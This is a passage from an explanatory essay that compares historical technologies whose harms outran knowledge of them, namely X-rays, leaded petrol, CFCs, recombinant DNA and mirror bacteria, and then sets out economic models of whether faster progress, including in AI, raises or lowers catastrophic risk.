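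The most important reply is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. This is evidence against the view that nuclear war was almost certain in any given decade. It also shows that people can live with an extremely dangerous technology for a long time, even when their institutions are far from adequate. Some historians credit fear of retaliation for the absence of nuclear war, and others credit a growing moral taboo against using the bomb.

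This reply doesn't support the claim that one field can't pull far ahead, because it concerns only what happened afterwards. It also can't rule out a small yearly chance of catastrophe, especially since people can look back only on dangers they have survived. If fear of retaliation has kept the peace, that peace also depends on keeping weapons ready to fire, which means officers must keep recognising false alarms in time.

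## Which other technologies ran ahead of knowledge of their harms?

The people who built the atomic bomb set out to make something dangerous. Most technologies have peaceful purposes, so their makers have less reason to look for danger. The table compares five such technologies, two of which have done no known harm. The dates show roughly how long each knowledge gap and governance gap lasted.

| Technology | First use | Harm shown | Effective control | Scale of harm | Field that found or predicted it |
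|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays and radium | 1896 (X-rays), early 1900s (radium) | 1896 (burns), 1902 (cancer), 1925 (swallowed radium) | In stages from 1928 | Hundreds of known deaths among early workers, and an unknown number of later cancers | Medicine |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924 (factory workers), 1960s–1970s (the public) | 1975–1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | Probably millions of early deaths | Medicine and geochemistry |
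| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | About 1930 | 1974 (predicted), 1985 (ozone hole) | 1987, tightened from 1990 | Extra skin cancers and cataracts | Atmospheric chemistry |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | None shown | 1974 (pause), 1976 (US guidelines) | None known | Molecular biology |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet made | Predicted in 2024 | Voluntary restraint so far | None yet, but possibly global | Synthetic biology, immunology and ecology |

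The dates of effective control are the most debatable, because they depend on how much control one thinks is enough.

### X-rays and radium

Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of December 1895, and within weeks doctors were using them to look for broken bones. During 1896, doctors and experimenters reported the first harms, which were burns and hair loss. These appeared soon after a long exposure and only where the rays had fallen. Cancer took longer to appear. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes on his own hands for Thomas Edison, died of it in 1904, and Edison gave up working with X-rays.

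Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898, and companies later sold it in tonics and in glowing paint for watch dials. From about 1917, American dial painters, most of them young women, used their lips to shape their brushes to a point and swallowed a little paint each time. The body deposits radium in bone, as it does calcium, so the radium went on irradiating the painters from inside for years. Harrison Martland, a pathologist in New Jersey, showed in 1925 that the radium was killing them.

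Protection also had to wait for advances in physics, because nobody could set a common limit while hospitals measured radiation in different ways. In 1928, an international congress agreed on a unit of exposure, the roentgen, and issued the first international safety recommendations. Numerical limits followed in the 1930s, but scientists still knew little about the effects of small doses. In the 1950s, when some shoe shops were still X-raying children's feet, the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays during pregnancy to childhood cancer.

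Doctors found X-ray burns within a year, but the effects of small doses took about sixty years to find. The cause is fairly obvious when someone's hand burns after they hold it in front of an X-ray tube, but it takes a comparison of large numbers of people to find out why a few of those exposed get cancer years later.

### Leaded petrol

Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. General Motors wanted more powerful engines, but these "knocked" because the petrol ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, found that adding tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous.

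According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. The head of the service asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that the company had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

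Sales of leaded gasoline began in 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within about a week, and another 35 had severe symptoms such as hallucinations. At least six more workers had died at two other plants. The companies blamed careless workers and said the public was safe. They could cite a government study that General Motors had paid for. General Motors' partner company had the right to comment on drafts of the study and approve them, and officials had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" in their letters.

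In May 1925, the Public Health Service held a conference on leaded petrol that lasted less than seven hours. An industry representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on lead, pointed out that one can control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country.

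The companies suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In the seven months it had, the committee studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure or wider use might still be harmful, and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government never did, and industry paid for all the research on the additive for the next 40 years.

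The industry's main scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in workers who did not handle the additive, and concluded that some lead was natural and harmless. When critics objected that everyone in the factory was exposed, he went to a remote farming village in Mexico and found lead in its residents too. But he also found it in their food and utensils, so he had shown only that lead was common, not that it was natural or safe.

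The geochemist Clair Patterson eventually exposed this mistake. He had measured the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, which required him to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because stray lead kept spoiling his samples. That experience led him to ask how much lead the environment had contained before people began mining it. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) treats the two men as the leading figures on opposite sides of the dispute. According to Needleman and Gee, independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

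Leaded petrol wasn't necessary. In 1921, Midgley drove to a meeting of engineers in a car that ran on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised alcohol for burning cleanly without knocking. Alcohol was expensive, but two dozen other industrial countries were using such blends by 1925. By then, Midgley and his employer had invested in lead and denied that there was any alternative. In 1936, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as unsafe. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), leaded petrol made up 90 per cent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976.

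The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the mid-1970s, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to reduce smog. Lead levels in children's blood then fell quickly. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. A UN-backed study from 2011 estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevented about 1.2 million early deaths a year. Even if that estimate is five times too high, leaded petrol killed millions of people over the decades, enough to count as a catastrophe by the definition used here.

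In 1925, nobody had shown that the small amounts of lead in exhaust would harm the public, and the committee's evidence was inconclusive. But the experts knew which studies would settle the question and asked for them. The governance gap prolonged the knowledge gap, because the companies that profited from the additive also controlled nearly all the research on it.

### How chemists discovered the danger of CFCs

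Midgley also developed CFCs, around 1930, and their danger was much harder to foresee. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, so they made homes safer. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids.

CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Nobody had a strong reason to study where they went, and the first evidence of where they went came from a new instrument.

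The British scientist James Lovelock had invented an extremely sensitive detector for trace gases. He used it to find CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland and then, in 1971, in every sample he took on a voyage from England to Antarctica. The atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, worked mainly on radioactive substances. His *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995) recounts how he became curious about what would happen to CFCs in the atmosphere. In 1973, he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his work, to let him study them as well. It agreed, provided he took the money from his existing projects. Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. Neither man had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry.

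They first considered how the lower atmosphere normally removes a gas. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and most compounds that contain hydrogen and carbon react with oxygen. CFC-11 is colourless, hardly dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes it. It drifts for decades until some of it rises to about 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone layer. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break the molecule apart and release chlorine atoms.

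Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, and it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground. Chlorine destroys it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction removes an ozone molecule. The second removes an oxygen atom that could have formed another ozone molecule, and releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. Molina and Rowland calculated that one chlorine atom would destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before something stopped it. When they published their warning in 1974, industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

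Scientists studying other problems had already worked out much of the chemistry that Rowland and Molina needed to answer their question. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine reactions in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had shown that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone in a similar way, which became important when governments and manufacturers were planning fleets of supersonic airliners.

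In 1975, two groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amounts of CFC-11 at different heights closely matched the predictions. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the evidence was convincing enough by 1976 for the United States to ban CFCs in spray cans after 1978. Knowing about the danger stopped total world production from growing, but other uses of CFCs increased, and production stayed at about a million tons a year until 1990.

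### The ozone hole

Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual loss of ozone, mostly high in the stratosphere. The actual loss over Antarctica was much more sudden, and nobody had predicted it.

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s with an instrument designed in the 1920s. They had set up the station for an international year of research, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Science in School (2010) describes how Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists, prepared a graph for an open day in 1983 to show that ozone levels had not changed in twenty years. Overall they had not, but he noticed that the spring values seemed to be falling. Further work confirmed the decline, and he published the finding in 1985 with Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner.

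In the 1960s, the ozone above Halley Bay in October would have formed a layer slightly more than 3 millimetres thick if brought to ground-level pressure. By October 1984, that layer would have been less than 2 millimetres thick. Satellite measurements soon showed the same decline over the whole south polar region.

Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains why it was a surprise. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally locked up in two compounds that leave ozone alone. A hole forms only if several things happen together:

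1. Temperatures fall below about −80 °C, and particles form from nitric acid and water.
2. On the surface of these particles, the two harmless compounds react and release chlorine gas.
3. Sunlight returns after the polar night and splits the chlorine gas into atoms.
4. The atoms destroy ozone in a chain of reactions that repeats rapidly.
5. Winds circling the pole trap the cold air and bring in more reactive chlorine from above.

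Chemists took about two years to identify the main steps in the ozone loss. One step requires two ClO molecules to combine, so the rate of loss depends on the square of the ClO concentration. Crutzen estimates that the stratosphere contained about six times as much chlorine as it would naturally, and that ozone loss was therefore 36 times as fast. The squared relationship also helps explain why early measurements gave little warning. When ClO grew by 4 per cent a year, the rate of loss grew by about 8 per cent.

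In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which initially required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, and production has almost stopped. Farman notes in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that by March 1989 ministers meeting in Brussels had accepted the need for a complete phase-out, but he credits "good fortune rather than good judgement".

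Molina and Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, about 44 years after the chemicals were introduced. Governments took another 13 years to agree on a treaty, but they did so only two years after the ozone hole was announced. They responded much less to the slow, uncertain loss predicted in 1974 than to a hole they could see on a map.

### What if industry had used bromine?

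Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, considered in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), how much worse this could have been. He did so again in an autobiographical chapter of Crutzen and Brauch (2016), *Paul J. Crutzen*. Bromine is chemically similar to chlorine, and industry could have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. But atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. It can also form an ozone hole without the cold particles that chlorine needs, because most of it is already in a reactive form.

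Crutzen thinks that in that case the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole "everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s", probably before chemists had the knowledge to identify the problem or the instruments to make the critical measurements. He points out that before 1974 nobody worried about what chlorine or bromine might do to the atmosphere, and concludes that humanity was "extremely lucky".

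This is an expert's judgement about a history that didn't happen, and parts of it are open to question. Scientists were already measuring ozone in many places by the 1970s, so they would have noticed a worldwide loss quickly, even if they couldn't explain it. Crutzen also doesn't estimate how many people would have died. Bromine is much scarcer than chlorine, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason not to use it on such a scale. But this reason had nothing to do with ozone, so it was still luck that the cheaper element was also less dangerous.

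The real history also involved luck. Crutzen thinks that if Farman's team had given up its measurements in the harsh Antarctic conditions, people might have found the ozone hole much later and felt less urgency about a treaty. A hole might then also have developed at high northern latitudes, where far more people live.

Tetraethyl lead and CFCs count against the premise that a technology becomes uncontrollably dangerous only when its field is far ahead of the others. Midgley found tetraethyl lead in an old German patent, and a Belgian chemist had made CFCs in the 1890s, so neither came from a field that was far ahead. CFCs proved controllable, so they don't refute the premise, but if Crutzen is right, slightly different chemistry could have made them a clear counterexample.

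They also support part of the reassuring argument. An instrument for detecting trace gases, a debate about aeroplanes and a long record of Antarctic measurements helped to reveal a danger that refrigerator makers had no reason to study. The clean laboratory that Patterson built to date the Earth also helped to reveal lead pollution. People have more ways to stumble on a harm when other fields are well developed, but nothing guarantees that they will do so in time. The growth of the CFC industry, for example, did not ensure that Lovelock would sail in 1971 rather than 1991.

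### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University made the first such molecules in 1972. Berg had also planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, but he postponed this when another biologist worried that the bacterium might spread and cause cancer.

By 1973, the methods were easy enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to pause certain types of experiment until the risks could be assessed. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

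They agreed to match safety measures to the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed more hazardous would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that scientists shouldn't do the most dangerous experiments with the methods then available. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research, turned the principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

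The feared epidemics never happened, and the authorities relaxed many of the rules from the late 1970s onwards as experience accumulated. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The precautions may have prevented a disaster, or most of the experiments may never have been very dangerous, and the record fits both explanations equally well. Asilomar therefore doesn't prove that early restraint works, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Either way, the pause did little harm, since it lasted about seven months.

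Agreement was also easier than it would be for most technologies because few laboratories could do the work, many depended on the same funder, and hardly any industry existed to object. Even so, the agreement did not bind everyone. The Soviet Union was then starting a large secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The meeting at Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents and largely left deliberate misuse aside.

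### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse them all at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

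In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. According to JCVI, the genomics institute founded by one of them, the 38 authors came from nine countries and also published a 300-page technical report. Some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most were at first sceptical of the danger.

They worried that immune systems, which recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, might not respond properly to reversed ones. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. The bacteria might therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species, including humans.

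Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could find enough food in the wild. Most natural food has the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the environment contains enough of these for common bacteria to grow. The researchers also doubt that containment would be enough, because laboratories have accidents, and once someone had made a version weakened for safety, others could make one without the safeguards. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places but could not remove the bacteria from the wild.

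All this is a prediction about an organism that doesn't exist. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the worst outcomes. Scientists can test parts of the argument safely, for example by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. But they can't safely settle the whole question by building the bacterium, so they can't rely on trial and error, which worked tolerably well for X-ray burns.

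Forgoing mirror bacteria should mean giving up relatively little. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without the bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue. They would prohibit attempts to make the bacteria and a few of the most important steps towards them. A company that had already built its business on mirror bacteria would probably have found their argument much less persuasive.

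There also seems to be time before anyone can build a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues thought that doing so was at least a decade away and would take large investments. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. This slow progress protects people, at least while they use the time to agree on rules.

The group planned further meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to scrutinise its findings and discuss what to do. That year, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about how severe the risk is and how early in the research any restrictions should begin. As of 2026, nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so scientists have not yet faced much temptation to abandon restraint.

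Knowledge of the possible harm from mirror organisms is ahead of the technology, but people from many fields had to look for it deliberately. Biologists had discussed these organisms for years before anyone completed a thorough study of the danger.

### How the choice of cases misleads

Three of the five technologies in this table did serious harm, too selective a sample to show how often technologies in general do. X-rays, leaded petrol and CFCs are famous cases because they did harm, and the other two are included because scientists feared they would. Most technologies, such as zips and ballpoint pens, never get into such lists.

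Larger collections also can't show what share of technologies do serious harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers 14 cases, including asbestos, medical radiation, the ozone hole and mad cow disease. It found that some of the costly consequences could not have been foreseen, while in other cases people clearly ignored warnings. If the 14 cases came from 100 comparable technologies, 14 per cent did serious harm, but if they came from 10,000, only 0.14 per cent did. Nobody knows the right total, partly because there is no agreed way to count technologies. For example, one could count CFCs as a single technology or count each compound separately.

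The choice of authors may matter as well. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of them had taken part in the events they described. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer. Such people know the details well, but someone whose warning proved right may be less interested in warnings that proved wrong. We would need to count false alarms too in order to judge how much weight to give the next warning.

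Other errors make the record look too reassuring. A list of safe technologies drawn up in 1970 would probably have included CFCs. Their harm took about 44 years to discover, and no technology introduced since 1982 has been in use that long. Some products that seem harmless today may therefore belong in the table, although better instruments and more scientists should help people find such harms sooner.

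To measure how often technologies run ahead of knowledge of their harms, researchers would have to choose technologies without regard to harm, follow each for decades, and record what experts had predicted. This would still leave out the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to study a technology that had killed everyone.

Suppose ten dangerous technologies each had a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Historians in the worlds that survived would see no extinctions in their records, and neither would historians in a world where the technologies had been perfectly safe. Some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence about the risk. Others think it is evidence of safety, because we were more likely to survive in a safe world. Even on their view, surviving all ten would favour perfect safety over a 10 per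 cent risk from each technology by only about three to one.

Smaller catastrophes are easier to learn from because people survive to record them. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity, which is evidence about how likely such a catastrophe was. Suppose *n* technologies each had the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent level, we can reject any value of *p* that makes this less than 5 per cent. That rules out chances above about 26 per cent each if there were 10 such technologies, or about 3 per cent each if there were 100.

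Neither limit is very comforting, and nobody knows whether 10 or 100 is closer to the right number. Any such limit also holds only if future technologies are about as dangerous as past ones, which is much of what people disagree about.

The historical record therefore doesn't support any particular rate of catastrophe. It does show that a product can be widely used for decades before anyone discovers its harm. One ordinary commercial product, leaded petrol, probably killed millions of people, even though experts had warned about it before it went on sale.

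## Does faster progress raise or lower total risk?

As long as governments keep nuclear missiles ready to fire, every year brings some chance that an officer will mistake a false alarm for a real attack. If later inventions could remove that danger, slow progress would prolong it. But faster progress could bring new weapons sooner and leave people less time to learn from mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on where the risk comes from.

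In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) built a model to compare these effects. It covers only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, but the same arithmetic gives the chance of a first catastrophe of any size.

### Adding up the hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.999, and the chance of getting through 100 years is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90.5 per cent. An easier way to get nearly the same answer is to add up the yearly hazards, which gives a cumulative hazard *H* of 0.10, and then use

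chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

This gives 9.5 per cent.

Now suppose the hazard rate depends only on the world's level of technology. The time spent at each level is 1 divided by the speed of progress, in levels per year. Each level therefore adds its hazard rate divided by that speed:

cumulative hazard = sum, over all levels, of (hazard rate at that level ÷ speed of passing through it)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the same thing as an integral, ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA, where A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level.

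This kind of risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level, is called state risk. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the state risk, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. Slower progress would still take the world through those levels and would keep it at each one for longer, though people living through the acceleration would see the yearly risk rise and might conclude that faster progress was a mistake.

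Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall sharply, but people would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century.

The argument for faster progress works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If people stopped all progress at a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, their chance of surviving would be about 37 per cent for 1,000 years and less than 1 per cent for 5,000. But if more advanced technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is certain eventually, at any speed, and rushing may bring it much closer. The average wait is 1,000 years at a permanent hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, but only 100 years at 1 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations might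 reasonably prefer slower progress.

### When the danger comes from the step itself

Transition risk comes from moving to a new level of technology. One example is the fear that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. The danger came from the test itself and not from the years after it, so holding the same test a year earlier would have brought the danger forward without increasing it.

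Speed affects total risk if steps taken close together are more dangerous than the same steps taken further apart. A laboratory that starts its second experiment before it has understood the first can't correct its mistakes in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly hazard proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta).

Suppose the world has to pass through 100 levels of technology, after which it will be safe. It passes through one level a year, and the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. That is roughly today's hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and it matches a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed of progress.

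| Case | Yearly hazard | Years | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Double speed, hazard unchanged (ζ = 0) | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Double speed, hazard proportional to speed (ζ = 1) | 0.2% | 50 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Double speed, hazard proportional to speed squared (ζ = 2) | 0.4% | 50 | 0.20 | 18.1% |

In general, multiplying the speed by *m* multiplies the yearly hazard by *m*^ζ and divides the number of years by *m*, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard by *m*^(ζ−1). Faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

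In practice both kinds of risk are probably present. Suppose the state of the world adds 0.08 per cent to the yearly hazard, and the speed of progress adds 0.02 per cent times the square of the speed, where the original speed is 1. At the original speed, the total is again 0.1 per cent.

| Speed | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
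| Original | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Four times | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Doubling the speed is safest here, because going any faster adds more transition risk than the state risk it removes. If we swap the two figures, with 0.02 per cent coming from the state of the world and 0.08 per cent from speed, the safest speed is half the original. Nobody has measured either figure for the real world.

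A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but the safest speed is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in their abstract that the safest speed "may easily be high". 2PM takes this as a reason for leaders to accelerate through danger. That goes too far, because the safest speed could also be lower than today's.

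If all the risk is transition risk, stopping for good is safest, because it avoids the later experiments altogether. Slowing down only postpones them.

### Spending on safety

So far the hazard has depended only on technology, but people can also pay to reduce it. They can fund ways of detecting new diseases, for example, or forgo a profitable but risky product. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with the equation

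hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and x is the share of this that they actually consume. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, the hazard doubles. If they keep consuming the same amount, x halves, which divides the hazard by four. Combined with the doubling from technology, this cuts the hazard in half. A richer society can therefore become safer without consuming less than before.

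Whether it chooses to do so depends on how much people value additional consumption. Economists often describe this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, so rich people lose relatively little by giving up some consumption, but they still lose everything if they die. In the model, a society that balances consumption against the risk of death well has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

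The hazard then rises and later falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. In their simulation, with γ at 1.5, the hazard starts falling about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. Leaping forward ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some values to make the curve easy to see, so these numbers aren't forecasts.

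There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy reports in his newsletter New Things Under the Sun that drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2 to more than 10 per cent of American patents. But people buy medicines to protect themselves, and they have much less reason to pay for protection that benefits the whole world. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort because it leaves out regulation and spending that also prevents smaller disasters.

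The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's earlier solo version of the model. According to a summary of Thorstad's argument, that version assumed that consumption causes the risk, but the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism.

The assumption of good policy is harder to defend. An online commenter on a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The nuclear arms race fits this description, since the superpowers built up their arsenals while getting richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a policy failure could reverse their result, though they think it would have to be severe and lasting.

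Safety spending also affects transition risk. Once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the model if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), rather than below 1. With the values above, this threshold is 5. The threshold is higher because some precautions protect against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might leak. But each of the ten laboratories needs its own safety equipment, so this effect may be much weaker in practice.

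### Speeding up one field

The model's biggest simplification is its single level of technology. That level includes both vaccines and engineered viruses, so raising it increases protection and danger together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which is nearly the opposite of one field advancing faster than the rest. Fields that draw on each other tend to grow together, but not closely enough to guarantee balanced acceleration.

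They give an example where the result fails. Suppose the hazard rises with technology but falls as protective tools and policies improve, and they improve at a fixed pace however fast technology advances. Accelerating technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero.

In a less extreme example, with numbers invented for illustration, the hazard is proportional to the ratio of a dangerous technology to the knowledge that protects against it, and is 0.1 per cent a year when the two are level. The world becomes safe when both are about 7.4 times as advanced as today, which takes 100 years if both grow by 2 per cent a year. Whichever reaches that level first stays there until the other catches up. The table shows the effect of doubling one or both growth rates.

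| What grows twice as fast | Years until both arrive | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Both | 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Only the dangerous technology | 100 | 0.17 | 15.8% |
| Only the protective knowledge | 100 | 0.06 | 6.1% |

If only the dangerous technology speeds up, it is 2.7 times as advanced as the protective knowledge after 50 years, and the knowledge takes another 50 years to catch up. Speeding up everything halves the cumulative hazard, but the same acceleration applied only to the dangerous technology raises it by about 70 per cent. This is why some people favour differential technological development, the policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

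Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result doesn't support speeding up AI alone, unless AI improves protection at least as much as it increases danger. Many readers miss this limit. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! article on their work, concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

### What a delay can buy

A pause can lower total risk if people use the time to learn how to protect themselves. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 a year during a one-year pause, and the cumulative hazard after the pause is 0.10. The pause adds 0.001, which is 1 per cent of the later hazard. It therefore lowers total risk if a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by more than 1 per cent.

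*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a company developing advanced AI. In Gan's model, running a powerful system creates state risk, training a stronger one creates transition risk, and safety research reduces both for all later systems. The company can first put all its computing power into safety research, then develop the same systems on a delayed schedule.

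In Gan's example, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet a limit on monthly risk, so the company would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes to safety, so the research would take at least 17 months. Development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 8 per cent under one version of the delayed schedule.

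The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. If it provides very little, the delay mostly adds state risk. A rival company might also catch up during the delay, which Gan models only as a deadline.

Delaying a technology does more harm if it would protect people from other dangers. In an early analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Nick Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safely developed AI would almost eliminate them. Under these assumptions, getting AI a year earlier removes about 0.16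 points of other risk. This lowers total risk unless it also raises the risk from AI by more than 3.3 per cent of its original value.

Whether hurrying would raise the risk that much depends on how quickly safety research reduces it. Beckstead supposes that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 per cent to 2.5. Losing one of those years would then add 0.125 percentage points to the risk on average, and hurrying would be slightly safer. If 10 years of research were enough to halve the risk, losing a year would add 0.25 points, and hurrying would be more dangerous.

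The balance also changes if AI makes up a larger share of the total risk. If the risk from AI were ten times all other risks combined, an increase of only 0.12 per cent would cancel the benefit of getting AI a year early. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and listed many other limitations. For example, AI might not prevent nuclear war, and it could matter a great deal which country developed AI first.

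### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if faster progress raises the risk, people might accept some added risk in return for a better life. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much they should accept. In one of his examples, which Clancy describes, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can use the AI for as long as they like and then stop.

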